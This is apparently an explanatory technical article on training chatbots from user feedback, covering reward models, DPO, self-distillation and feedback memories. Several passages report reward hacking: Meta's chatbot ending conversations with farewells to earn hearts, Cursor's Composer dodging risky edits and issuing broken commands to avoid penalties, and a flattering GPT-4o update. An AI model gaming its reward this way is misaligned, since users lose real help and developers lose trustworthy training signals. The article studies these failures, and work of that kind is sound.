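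The problem is worse in longer conversations. A user who presses thumbs-up on the tenth answer may be pleased with the ninth, or relieved that the chatbot has finally understood the question. Neither loss function can determine how much each answer contributed to the rating.

### Training a reward model

DPO and KTO adjust the chatbot only on answers that somebody has rated. A reward model can also score new answers that no user has seen, so a limited number of ratings can guide a large amount of training. The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced so that it reads a conversation and outputs a score. Developers train it to score the preferred answer in a pair above the rejected one or, if they have single ratings instead of pairs, to predict the probability of a thumbs-up.

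The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as maximising the average of

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own weights, and the second term is the charge for moving away from the reference model. DPO comes from the same objective, but a rearrangement of the mathematics removes the need for a separate reward model.

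Single ratings can train a reward model almost as well as paired comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a public dataset of paired answers and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap was marginal with more than 100,000 examples. However, paid annotators had judged every answer in this dataset, and ordinary users are less thorough.

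### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta used ratings from the public in their main experiment. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do this for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to continued use of the product. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

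They trained a reward model on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, and included enough answers with hearts to make up 10% of the data. Collecting those 100,000 hearts at the normal rate takes around 100 million answers, far more than a town library could gather. The other 900,000 examples were answers without a heart, which counted as negative. Because hearts are so rare, nearly all of these must be answers that users didn't react to.

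Given one answer with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) with the change in the rate of hearts when each version was tried on real users. None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so this result is better evidence for using the score to check ordinary updates than for using it as a training target. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones and tended to penalise appropriate refusals.

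To test the effect of rewarding predicted hearts, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training favoured the one with the best score. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

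| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are real but small in absolute terms. A 28% rise takes hearts from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million answers. The 9.7% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to nearly 19%. The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the higher weight, and both versions gave more unsafe answers, although Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the model earned more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

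The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Users often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot therefore also learned to say goodbye when there had been no pleasant conversation. With the higher weight, it sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it replied with a farewell turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without them.

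This is reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not want. Han and colleagues limited it by choosing the lower weight, but the share of answers containing "bye" still nearly tripled. They suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but did not test this.

Another team with a chatbot in public use was more pessimistic. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models predicting thumbs-up agreed well with the team's main reward model but were unsuitable as direct training targets. Users tended to rate final answers but not clarifying questions, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also gave thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where compliments and good wishes are common. The share of positive ratings varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that the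 predictor could score well by recognising the use, regardless of the answer's quality. It also relied too heavily on whether the user had sounded satisfied before the answer. The team now uses the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking sampled answers.

Cursor retrains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. It also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers were discarding examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. The developers fixed the first problem by changing the reward and the second by counting broken commands as failures.

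In these cases a developer could spot the odd behaviour and trace it to a flaw in the scoring. Changes in tone are harder to catch. OpenAI believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train its flattering GPT‑4o update helped weaken the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from the chatbot's past answers. In Meta's data, farewells usually came when a user was leaving happy, so "bye" was a reasonable predictor of a heart. Once the chatbot had learned to say "bye" everywhere, the word no longer predicted a heart, but the reward model's weights were fixed, so it kept giving those answers high scores.

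The same thing happens with any pattern that predicts good ratings without causing them. As training changes the chatbot, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) that the scores become least reliable for the kinds of answers the chatbot now gives most often. Training reinforces high-scoring answers whether or not they deserve their scores, so the chatbot tends to learn answers that the reward model overrates.

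The obvious remedy is to collect ratings on the chatbot's current answers and update the reward model. Such data is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Jackson and colleagues say they update Composer so often to keep the data on-policy, because older data would make training more likely to exaggerate a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. In live tests of Composer 1.5, their method increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.1%.

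### Refreshing the reward model

Fresh ratings can be much more useful than old ones. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several training schedules on a model with 9 billion weights. In the offline version, they collected all the ratings on the original model's answers, then trained a reward model once and the chatbot once. In the online version, they updated both after every 64 comparisons. Their best method also selected which answers to compare, using the pair on which 100 small variants of the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the offline version with 200,000. Updating the chatbot online without a reward model beat the offline version but did much worse than the online version that had one.

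Another reward model made the comparisons in place of human raters and also judged the final results, so the advantage might be smaller with real people. The choice of pairs also matters, and a company can control what paid annotators rate but not which responses users volunteer a thumbs-up for.

Updating a reward model carelessly can be worse than leaving it fixed. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) updated a small reward model while using it to train another model on mathematics problems. Without safeguards, the reward model's accuracy soon fell almost to chance, and the model trained with it performed worse than one trained with a fixed reward model. Balancing the updates prevented the collapse.

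*The Flip Side of RLHF* describes a way to train the reward model without new ratings. Wang and colleagues have the reward model score several of the chatbot's latest answers to the same prompt, then train it to separate the answers it scored above its own expected average from those it scored below. This raised the reward model's average accuracy on six tests modestly, from 76.0% to 77.3%. The method probably can't fix a mistake like Meta's, because a reward model that wrongly gives farewells high scores would treat them as good examples.

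In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much expert feedback is needed to keep a reward model useful. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and gave each answer a detailed critique and a score out of 100. To set an upper limit, they trained directly on the expert's scores. This took around 100,000 graded answers and raised the story score by 39 points and the planning score by 18.

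They then replaced the expert with a cheaper reward model, based on the same model as the one being trained. When the reward model had no expert feedback to learn from, it helped at first, but within a few hundred training steps the expert's scores were falling while the reward model's kept rising. Stopping at the best point captured only 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for plans.

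Adding fresh expert feedback to the reward model's instructions as a grading guide raised the figure for stories to about 35% and took roughly 3,000 expert grades. Almost all of that gain came from the first version of the guide. For plans, revised guides were no better than the original instructions.

Fine-tuning the reward model on fresh critiques worked much better. For stories, the researchers began with 20,000 graded answers and added 10,000 more from the chatbot's latest work every 800 steps. This achieved the full improvement with a third as much expert feedback as direct training. A schedule with up to 20 times less feedback achieved about 80% of the improvement. For plans, fine-tuning achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the feedback.

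Ye and Benton also restarted the chatbot's training from the beginning with reward models from different stages. The reward model trained only on the original chatbot's answers could not produce the full improvement, but those trained on later answers too could. Feedback on later answers had evidently made the reward models harder to exploit, as well as more up to date. The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and its expert is more patient and consistent than most people.

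The paper's most relevant result for thumbs ratings comes from a reward model that learned from the expert's scores without seeing the critiques. It had as much data as the most generous schedule provided, and each refresh brought it back into agreement with the expert, but within 200 steps the chatbot was again earning higher scores for worse stories. Reward models that learned from the critiques alone did about as well as those that had both. Part of the difference may be that the score-only model produced a number immediately, while the others wrote a critique before scoring. A thumbs rating contains even less information than a score out of 100.

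## Fine-tuning on written corrections

A written correction such as "No, it closes at 6 on Fridays" shows which word of an answer was wrong and what should replace it. DPO and KTO can't use such a sentence directly, because DPO trains only on pairs of answers and KTO only on verdicts on single answers. The simplest solution is to have a model rewrite the rejected answer using the correction, then train the chatbot on the rewrite.

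### Rewriting the rejected answer

In the library example, a model would read the question, the wrong answer and the visitor's correction, and write a new answer that gives 6. The developer can then train the chatbot to imitate the new answer, or use DPO with the new answer as the preferred one and the old answer as the rejected one.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did both with real conversations from WildChat. GPT-4o checked about 149,000 conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and found feedback in 12.8% of them. It then summarised what each user wanted, for example concise and direct answers, and wrote a new answer with that summary in its instructions. Some users wanted explicit or harmful material, so the instructions also asked for a safe answer. This produced 20,281 pairs of answers. In another version, the model being trained wrote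 both answers, one with the summary and one without.

The researchers fine-tuned three small models, first on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. They tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers to 805 requests with a reference model's answers, and corrects for length. Phi 3's win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9%, but it also rose to 32.5% after training on a comparison set without user feedback, for which GPT-4o wrote two answers to each request and chose the better one. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to write like GPT-4o. The user data also beat the comparison set by 2 points for Llama 3, but lost to it by about 1 point for Qwen 2. When Qwen 2 wrote its own pairs, the user data won by 42.6% to 38.3%. The two sets also contained different requests, so even these differences may not be due to the users' complaints.

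Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the complaint better in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They also started from WildChat, but to avoid training Llama-3.1-8B on ChatGPT's answers, they had Llama write replacements that fitted the surrounding messages. Llama then rewrote its own answers using the users' complaints, some of which may not have applied because they were about ChatGPT's answers. As a control, Llama wrote new answers without seeing the complaint or the earlier answer.

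Llama also summarised each user's past conversations in a short description, which the researchers call a persona. They used the DPO loss from the previous section but added the persona to the context when calculating each probability. The model therefore learns how to answer a user who fits that description, which should make it less likely to apply one person's tastes to everybody.

Many requests draw no complaint. For each of these, Llama generated 64 answers, a reward model that was given the persona scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. The control for this method used a reward model that wasn't given the persona.

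The table gives the results of both methods. For the test on users' own chats, OpenAI's o3 model read the history of each of 100 WildChat users, then judged whether that user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one.

| Training | Win rate on users' own chats | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites using the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
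| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

The complaints added nearly 6 points on users' own chats but only half a point on AlpacaEval, which is consistent with complaints mostly revealing what particular people want. In a small human study, ten participants each judged 50 answers and preferred both methods' answers to the untrained Llama's more than 70% of the time. The participants did not compare either method with its control, so the study can't show how much the complaints or personas helped.

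Filtering the rewrites improved results far more than the complaints did. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original and used a second filter to remove low-quality examples. With both filters, training on rewrites raised the win rate on users' chats by 23.4 points and the average of two standard tests by 17.7, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without them. Some of the feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier request, and *WildReward* (2026) found that some WildChat users complained when a chatbot had correctly refused them.

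A reward model can detect that a rewrite is rude or rambling, but not whether it gives the right closing time for a particular library. It might discard the correction "6" because the original answer was better written, or keep a false correction because the new answer reads well.

Jin and colleagues also tested rewriting on mathematics, with simulated users. For each of 10,000 incorrect solutions, the simulated user pointed out the faulty step without explaining how to fix it. Training Llama on its own rewrites raised its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users always identified the right step because human annotators had already located the errors. The experiment had no control in which Llama rewrote the solutions without the hint.

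### Scoring each word with the user's reply

A rewrite usually changes more than the user asked for. One that corrects a closing time may also be longer or more formal, and training on it teaches the model those changes too. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using the user's next message to score each token of the original answer, which they keep unchanged.

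A model can often improve an answer once it has read the user's complaint, and their method relies on this. They give the model the complaint in advance, measure how this changes the probability of each token in the original answer, and train the model to make the same changes without seeing the complaint. This is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model to answer as it would if it had some extra information.

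The score for the $i$th token of the answer, which the researchers call its advantage, is:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the token's probability when the model has seen the user's next message, and $p_i$ is its probability when it hasn't. Both also depend on the earlier part of the answer. Training raises the token's probability if the score is positive, meaning that the message makes the token more likely, and lowers it if the score is negative.

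In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the chatbot to answer YES or NO. It answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The table shows the model's options just after "YES", with probabilities invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Next token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (the start of the filler) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
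| End of the answer | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The comma's score is the logarithm of 0.05/0.60, and the score for ending the answer is the logarithm of 0.90/0.30. The word "YES" should score close to zero, because the complaint gives the model no reason to change that word. A thumbs-down would have counted against "YES" as well.

The full loss compares all the possible next tokens at every position in the answer:

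$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

SDPO stands for self-distillation policy optimization. Here $x$ is the conversation up to the user's question, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the $i$th token, and $o$ is the user's next message. KL is again the divergence, now between the model's probabilities without and with that message. The bar over the second $\pi_\theta$ means that the update treats the probabilities with the message as a fixed target. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore complaints. If "anything else" counts as a single token, the position after "YES" adds $0.60 \times 2.48 - 0.30 \times 1.10 + 0.10 \times 0.69$, or about 1.23, to the loss. It would add nothing if the model gave the same probabilities with and without the complaint.

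When the model learns from a live conversation, the algorithm is:

1. The model answers the user, and the system records the probability of each token.
2. The user sends another message.
3. The system adds this message to the original prompt, and the same model recalculates the probability of each token in its old answer. It doesn't write a new one.
4. The system updates the weights to bring the recorded probabilities closer to the recalculated ones, then repeats the process with the next exchange.

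In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues used a simpler calculation that scores only the tokens in the answer. Averaged over many answers written by the model being trained, this gives the same update as the full loss. For a single answer, though, it loses information about what the model should have said instead. In the library example, "8" would get a large negative score, but "6" would get no score because the chatbot didn't write it. As with a thumbs-down, training would lower the probability of "8" without favouring "6" over other times, whereas the full loss would directly raise the probability of "6".

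### Results with real conversations

The main experiment used conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected from WildChat because they contained feedback. About 14,000 of them included at least one message after the first answer, and these gave around 50,000 examples of an answer followed by a user's reaction. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written all the answers, so the four models being trained were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes, some of which they might not have made themselves. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their loss only an approximation of the loss for live conversations.

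The table shows each model's scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the next two columns come from the benchmark Arena-Hard, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Maths and coding | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
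| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The only clear decline is in Qwen3-4B's score on maths and coding, though the same model made by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Many of the other gains are too small to mean much. IFEval has 541 prompts, so an increase of 0.2 points is about one more prompt answered correctly.

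The models improved when the researchers used the users' reactions to score GPT's logged answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers instead lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

Self-distillation also seems to depend less on filtering than rewriting does. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, most of which probably contained no feedback. The model's gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its maths and coding score fell by 0.6, but its performance did not collapse generally. One reason is that an unrelated message has little effect on the scores. If a user receives a draft email and then asks for the product of two numbers, the question barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email.

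This helps with irrelevant messages but not with mistaken corrections, which the model may find as convincing as true ones.

### Results with simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users to test whether a model could learn one person's preferences from replies to its answers. Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted short, casual summaries that a beginner could understand, and Qwen3-4B learned from its replies. After 50 interactions, or about three updates to the weights, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. After 200 interactions, it won more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to wanting detailed, professional answers, the model soon reversed its style. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

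Qwen3-8B also judged the comparisons in the summary test, so the trained model was learning to produce what its evaluator preferred. Style is also easy to learn from feedback, because every reply is about the same few habits. These experiments don't test whether a single correction, such as one to the library's Friday hours, would last.

*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three newer small models and simulated users who had preferences about writing style. Plain self-distillation again worked well, with trained models beating the originals in 84.5% to 89% of comparisons. But Hwang and colleagues object that it is unclear which preferences a model has learned from raw conversations. In their own method, the model writes down its guesses about the user, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5,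 and revises them as more conversations arrive. These notes are in the model's context both during training and when it answers, and people can inspect them. The best version, which also kept summaries of past conversations, won 88.2% to 92.1% of comparisons.

### Deciding which parts of a reply to learn

A user's reply can contain a correction, a personal preference and a new request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, argue that self-distillation from the whole reply mixes these together. They tested self-distillation on MemoryBench, a benchmark that trains models on simulated feedback and then gives them new requests. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered Ministral3-14B's from 49.8 to 48.7.

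Their alternative first splits each user reply into parts and compares each part with the original request. A factual correction applies to any good answer to that request, so it should change the model's default behaviour. A request for a cooking analogy is optional, since an answer without one could be just as good. A request for an unrelated poem gives no feedback on the previous answer. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts of real users' replies as necessary corrections, 43% as optional refinements, and the other 38% as containing nothing to learn from.

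The researchers then train two small sets of additional weights. The first is trained on the necessary corrections by self-distillation and generates an initial answer. The second is trained on the optional refinements to decide whether to suggest a change to that answer. This is meant to prevent overgeneralisation, such as putting a cooking analogy in every explanation. With both sets, Qwen3-8B scored 55.9 on MemoryBench and Ministral3-14B scored 53.2.

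Training on real users' feedback from WildChat brought smaller gains, though on different tests. Ministral3-14B improved by about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. Lower-quality feedback may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first piece of feedback in each task was relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to do. Simulated feedback met all these conditions in 97% of tasks, and real feedback in 50.4%. After they matched the two sets by task type, the figures were 96.7% and 54%. Results with simulated users therefore probably overstate how quickly a model would learn from real users.

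Repeated self-distillation can also have side effects that no user asked for. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports severe losses of performance, a form of forgetting, when the training data changed from one stage to the next. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that repeated self-distillation made a model comply with more harmful requests, even though the simulated users had praised its refusals.

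### Training while the chatbot is in use

The real users in these experiments were all replying to ChatGPT, not to the model that learned from their replies. A chatbot that trains while people use it can learn from reactions to its own answers. Wang and colleagues built OpenClaw-RL to do this for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that carries out tasks on a user's computer.

A judge model reads each user reply and votes several times on the assistant's last action, and the majority vote becomes a score. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and recalculates the token probabilities, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the user's full message.

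The training loss is the sum of two parts. One uses the score to make the whole response more or less likely, and the other uses the hint to adjust individual tokens. Hints can make training unstable, because a vague or misleading one may push the model toward a very different answer. The judge therefore proposes several hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely next tokens least. The system also limits how much a hint can adjust any one token.

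Wang and colleagues tested this with three users, all simulated by Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, without bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases like "well done!". None stated these preferences in the opening message, so the assistant could get its first response right only if it had learned from earlier sessions. The table shows the average number of sessions before the assistant got its first response right three times in a row.

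| Training signal | One shared model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |

Hints contain more information than scores, but training on hints alone was the slowest way to learn, probably because usable corrections are much rarer. Training only on corrections also leaves out most of the evidence about whether users are satisfied.

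Two memory systems that stored information about the users without changing the weights took about 15 sessions in either arrangement. Training therefore had a clear advantage only when the users shared a model. That arrangement was unusually favourable, because the three users had different jobs and their preferences rarely conflicted. Unlike Cursor's live training of Composer, the experiment involved no real users. The preferences were also easy to check, since the researchers could count the words in a grading comment or look for bold text. OpenClaw-RL shows that a model can pick up such habits from conversation while in service, but not that it can learn new facts this way.

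### Training on answers together with their feedback

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach. The developer places the feedback before the question and trains the model to produce the answer that received it, without using a rewrite, a hint or a score. From the library's conversation, the model would learn that "8" is the kind of answer that leads a visitor to object. When the chatbot is in use, the developer places praise such as "Correct and clear" before every question, and the model writes the kind of answer that would receive it.

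If $c$ is the feedback, the trained model should approximate:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

The probability of an answer, given some feedback, is proportional to the probability that the original model writes that answer, multiplied by the probability that the answer receives that feedback. Suppose the original model gives the correct time, "6", a probability of 0.02 and the wrong time, "8", a probability of 0.08. If half the visitors who are told 6 reply "Right, thanks", but only 5% of those told 8 do so, the products are 0.010 and 0.004. With "Right, thanks" before the question, the fine-tuned model should therefore be more likely to answer 6 than 8. But if 20% of visitors who are told 8 thank the chatbot because they don't know the time is wrong, the product for "8" rises to 0.016 and the model is still more likely to answer 8.

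Luo and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and general reasoning, with GPT-5-nano supplying all the feedback. The first stage of training, which used a fixed set of answers, raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, compared with 30.4% for training on correct answers. In the second stage, the model wrote new answers with praise placed before the question, received feedback on them, and trained on the results. This raised its accuracy to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from a standard method that used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano.

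The model had clearly learned what the feedback meant. On one set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right when praise came before the question and only 17.1% when harsh criticism did. In a separate comparison, detailed comments in the style of a professional reviewer led to 35.3% accuracy, while vague, colloquial comments like those of an ordinary user led to 32.8%. That is still well above the untrained model's 27%, which is encouraging for using real complaints. However, for the first stage the researchers had selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. A company can't balance its data like this when it doesn't know which of its chatbot's answers are right.

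The choice of praise also made training unstable. Some positive comments described an answer as concise, so the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and shortened them again. The researchers fixed this by removing comments about length.

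## Storing corrections and retrieving them later

A feedback memory lets a chatbot use a correction in later conversations without any training. In the library example, the system has to store the visitor's remark about Friday and retrieve it when the next person asks.

### From a reply to a stored record

The system first decides whether a reply is worth saving. A language model usually does this, with the same risk of error as when it searches chat logs for feedback.

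The system then writes the record. Many designs store a key, which is the text the system will search, and a value, which is the text it will give to the model. The library's record might look like this:

- **Key:** "What time does the library close on Friday?"
- **Value:** "The library closes at 6 on Fridays, not 8."
- **Source and date:** a visitor to the website, 3 March.
- **Applies to:** Fridays only.

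A model can easily lose the source and the conditions when it condenses a conversation into a note. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found that giving models a summary instead of the full conversation helped them complete tasks but also increased contamination from information they should have dropped. The paper suggests that summaries keep useful content but omit how certain it was. In the library's case, "a visitor thinks it closes at 6" could become "it closes at 6".

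### Finding the record again

An embedding model turns the key into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. It has learned to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a new question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system compares this with every stored key. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\|q\|\,\|k\|} = \frac{\sum_i q_i k_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i k_i^2}}$$

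Here $q$ is the vector of the new question, $k$ is the vector of a stored key, and $q_i$ and $k_i$ are their $i$-th numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

The system retrieves the best match if its score reaches a threshold. The scores below are invented for illustration, with a threshold of 0.75.

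| New question | Similarity to the key | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "When do you close on Friday?" | 0.91 | The system retrieves the correction, as it should. |
| "Is it worth coming by at seven at the end of the week?" | 0.62 | The system misses the correction. |
| "When do you close on Saturday?" | 0.83 | The system retrieves the correction, but it doesn't apply. |

No threshold fixes both errors, because the Saturday question scores higher than the unusually worded Friday question. Raising the threshold to 0.85 excludes the Saturday question but still misses the Friday one. Lowering it to 0.60 catches the Friday question but still wrongly includes the Saturday one.

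Rewriting the question before the search can help. *HiMeS* (2026) describes a memory system for personal assistants in which a model is instructed to fill in whatever the user left out, using the earlier conversation. "And tomorrow?" could become "What time does the library close tomorrow, Friday?", which is much closer to the stored key. The model is also instructed to add a summary of any answers the user thought were wrong.

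The system then adds the record to the context. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces a prompt template for the memory system Mem0. The template lists the retrieved memories and includes instructions to stay consistent with them and to proceed as usual if none is relevant. The second instruction gives the model a chance to ignore the Friday record when someone asks about Saturday, but only if the record mentions Friday.

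### The chance that a correction works

A correction changes a later answer only if the system saves it, the search retrieves it, and the model follows it. Suppose the system saves 95% of corrections properly, the search finds 80% of the saved ones when someone needs them, and the model follows 90% of those it receives. The overall success rate is:

$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.684$$

Almost a third of corrections therefore fail, although no single step fails more than a fifth of the time. Improving retrieval, the weakest step, would help most. Raising its success rate to 0.95 would bring the overall rate to 0.81, while perfect saving would bring it only to 0.72.

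These rates are also invented, and their product leaves out the harm to Saturday visitors who receive Friday's closing time. It also counts a false correction that passes all three steps as a success.

### The first feedback memories

In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) built an early feedback memory for a language model. They revived an idea from AI research of the 1970s and 1980s that a program should recall its past failures. Their base model listed the steps for everyday goals, such as visiting a zoo, and sometimes got them wrong. One list, for example, allowed driving before getting into the car. A user could reply with a general rule, "Get in a car before driving", and a separately trained corrector model turned the rule into a specific edit.

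The researchers trained the corrector on 843 examples from paid workers, each with a faulty list, feedback and the right edit. The memory stored faulty lists as keys and feedback as values. When the base model wrote a new list, the system looked for a stored list with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.9. If it found one, it gave that list's feedback to the corrector.

When users gave feedback on the list being corrected, the corrector produced exactly the right edit 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a similar model without feedback. Recalled feedback helped less. On 72 lists that the researchers had made by altering earlier ones, for example by changing a bus to a train, the system got about 12 exactly right (16.7%), compared with about 5 (6.9%) without feedback. Exact matching is a harsh test because it counts a correct edit in different words as wrong. But a bad match can make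 the edits worse. With irrelevant feedback, the corrector's score fell to 3%, slightly below that of the model without any.

In *MemPrompt* (2022), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues removed the need for a trained corrector by putting the feedback into the prompt of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. They also had GPT-3 state its interpretation of each question. Asked for a word similar to "good", it might answer "wood" and explain that it was giving a word that sounds like "good". A user who wanted a synonym could correct this misunderstanding without knowing the right answer. The system stored the question with the user's clarification and attached the clarification to similar questions later. The prompt also included a few worked examples of how to use such clarifications.

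The users were simulated and gave feedback on only some of the mistakes. On questions about words, such as requests for synonyms and opposites, the memory raised the share that GPT-3 understood correctly from 37% to 98%. Filling the prompt with as much recent feedback as would fit, without any search, reached 80% and cost about three times as much. On word puzzles, this simpler method did as well as the memory, with 91% against 90%.

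The word questions suited the memory unusually well. They covered only five kinds of request, so one clarification could fix a whole class of mistakes, and similar wording usually meant a similar request. Finding relevant feedback was harder for moral questions about everyday behaviour. Lying on a time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party both involve lying to someone in authority, but the descriptions share few words. On the harder set of moral questions, an ordinary similarity search raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34.4% to only 38.5%. Accuracy reached 45.2% when the researchers trained another model to guess what feedback a new question would need, then searched for stored feedback resembling the guess.

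Madaan and colleagues expected companies to use such a memory between rounds of retraining, to avoid repeating mistakes and to collect training data. They tested only one user at a time and assumed that nobody would give false feedback on purpose.

### Do newer memory systems learn from feedback?

Memory software has become much more elaborate since MemPrompt. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three such systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, could learn from users. It combined 11 datasets covering legal, academic and general tasks in two languages. A language model played the user and commented on the answers to four fifths of the tasks. The systems stored these comments, then attempted the remaining fifth.

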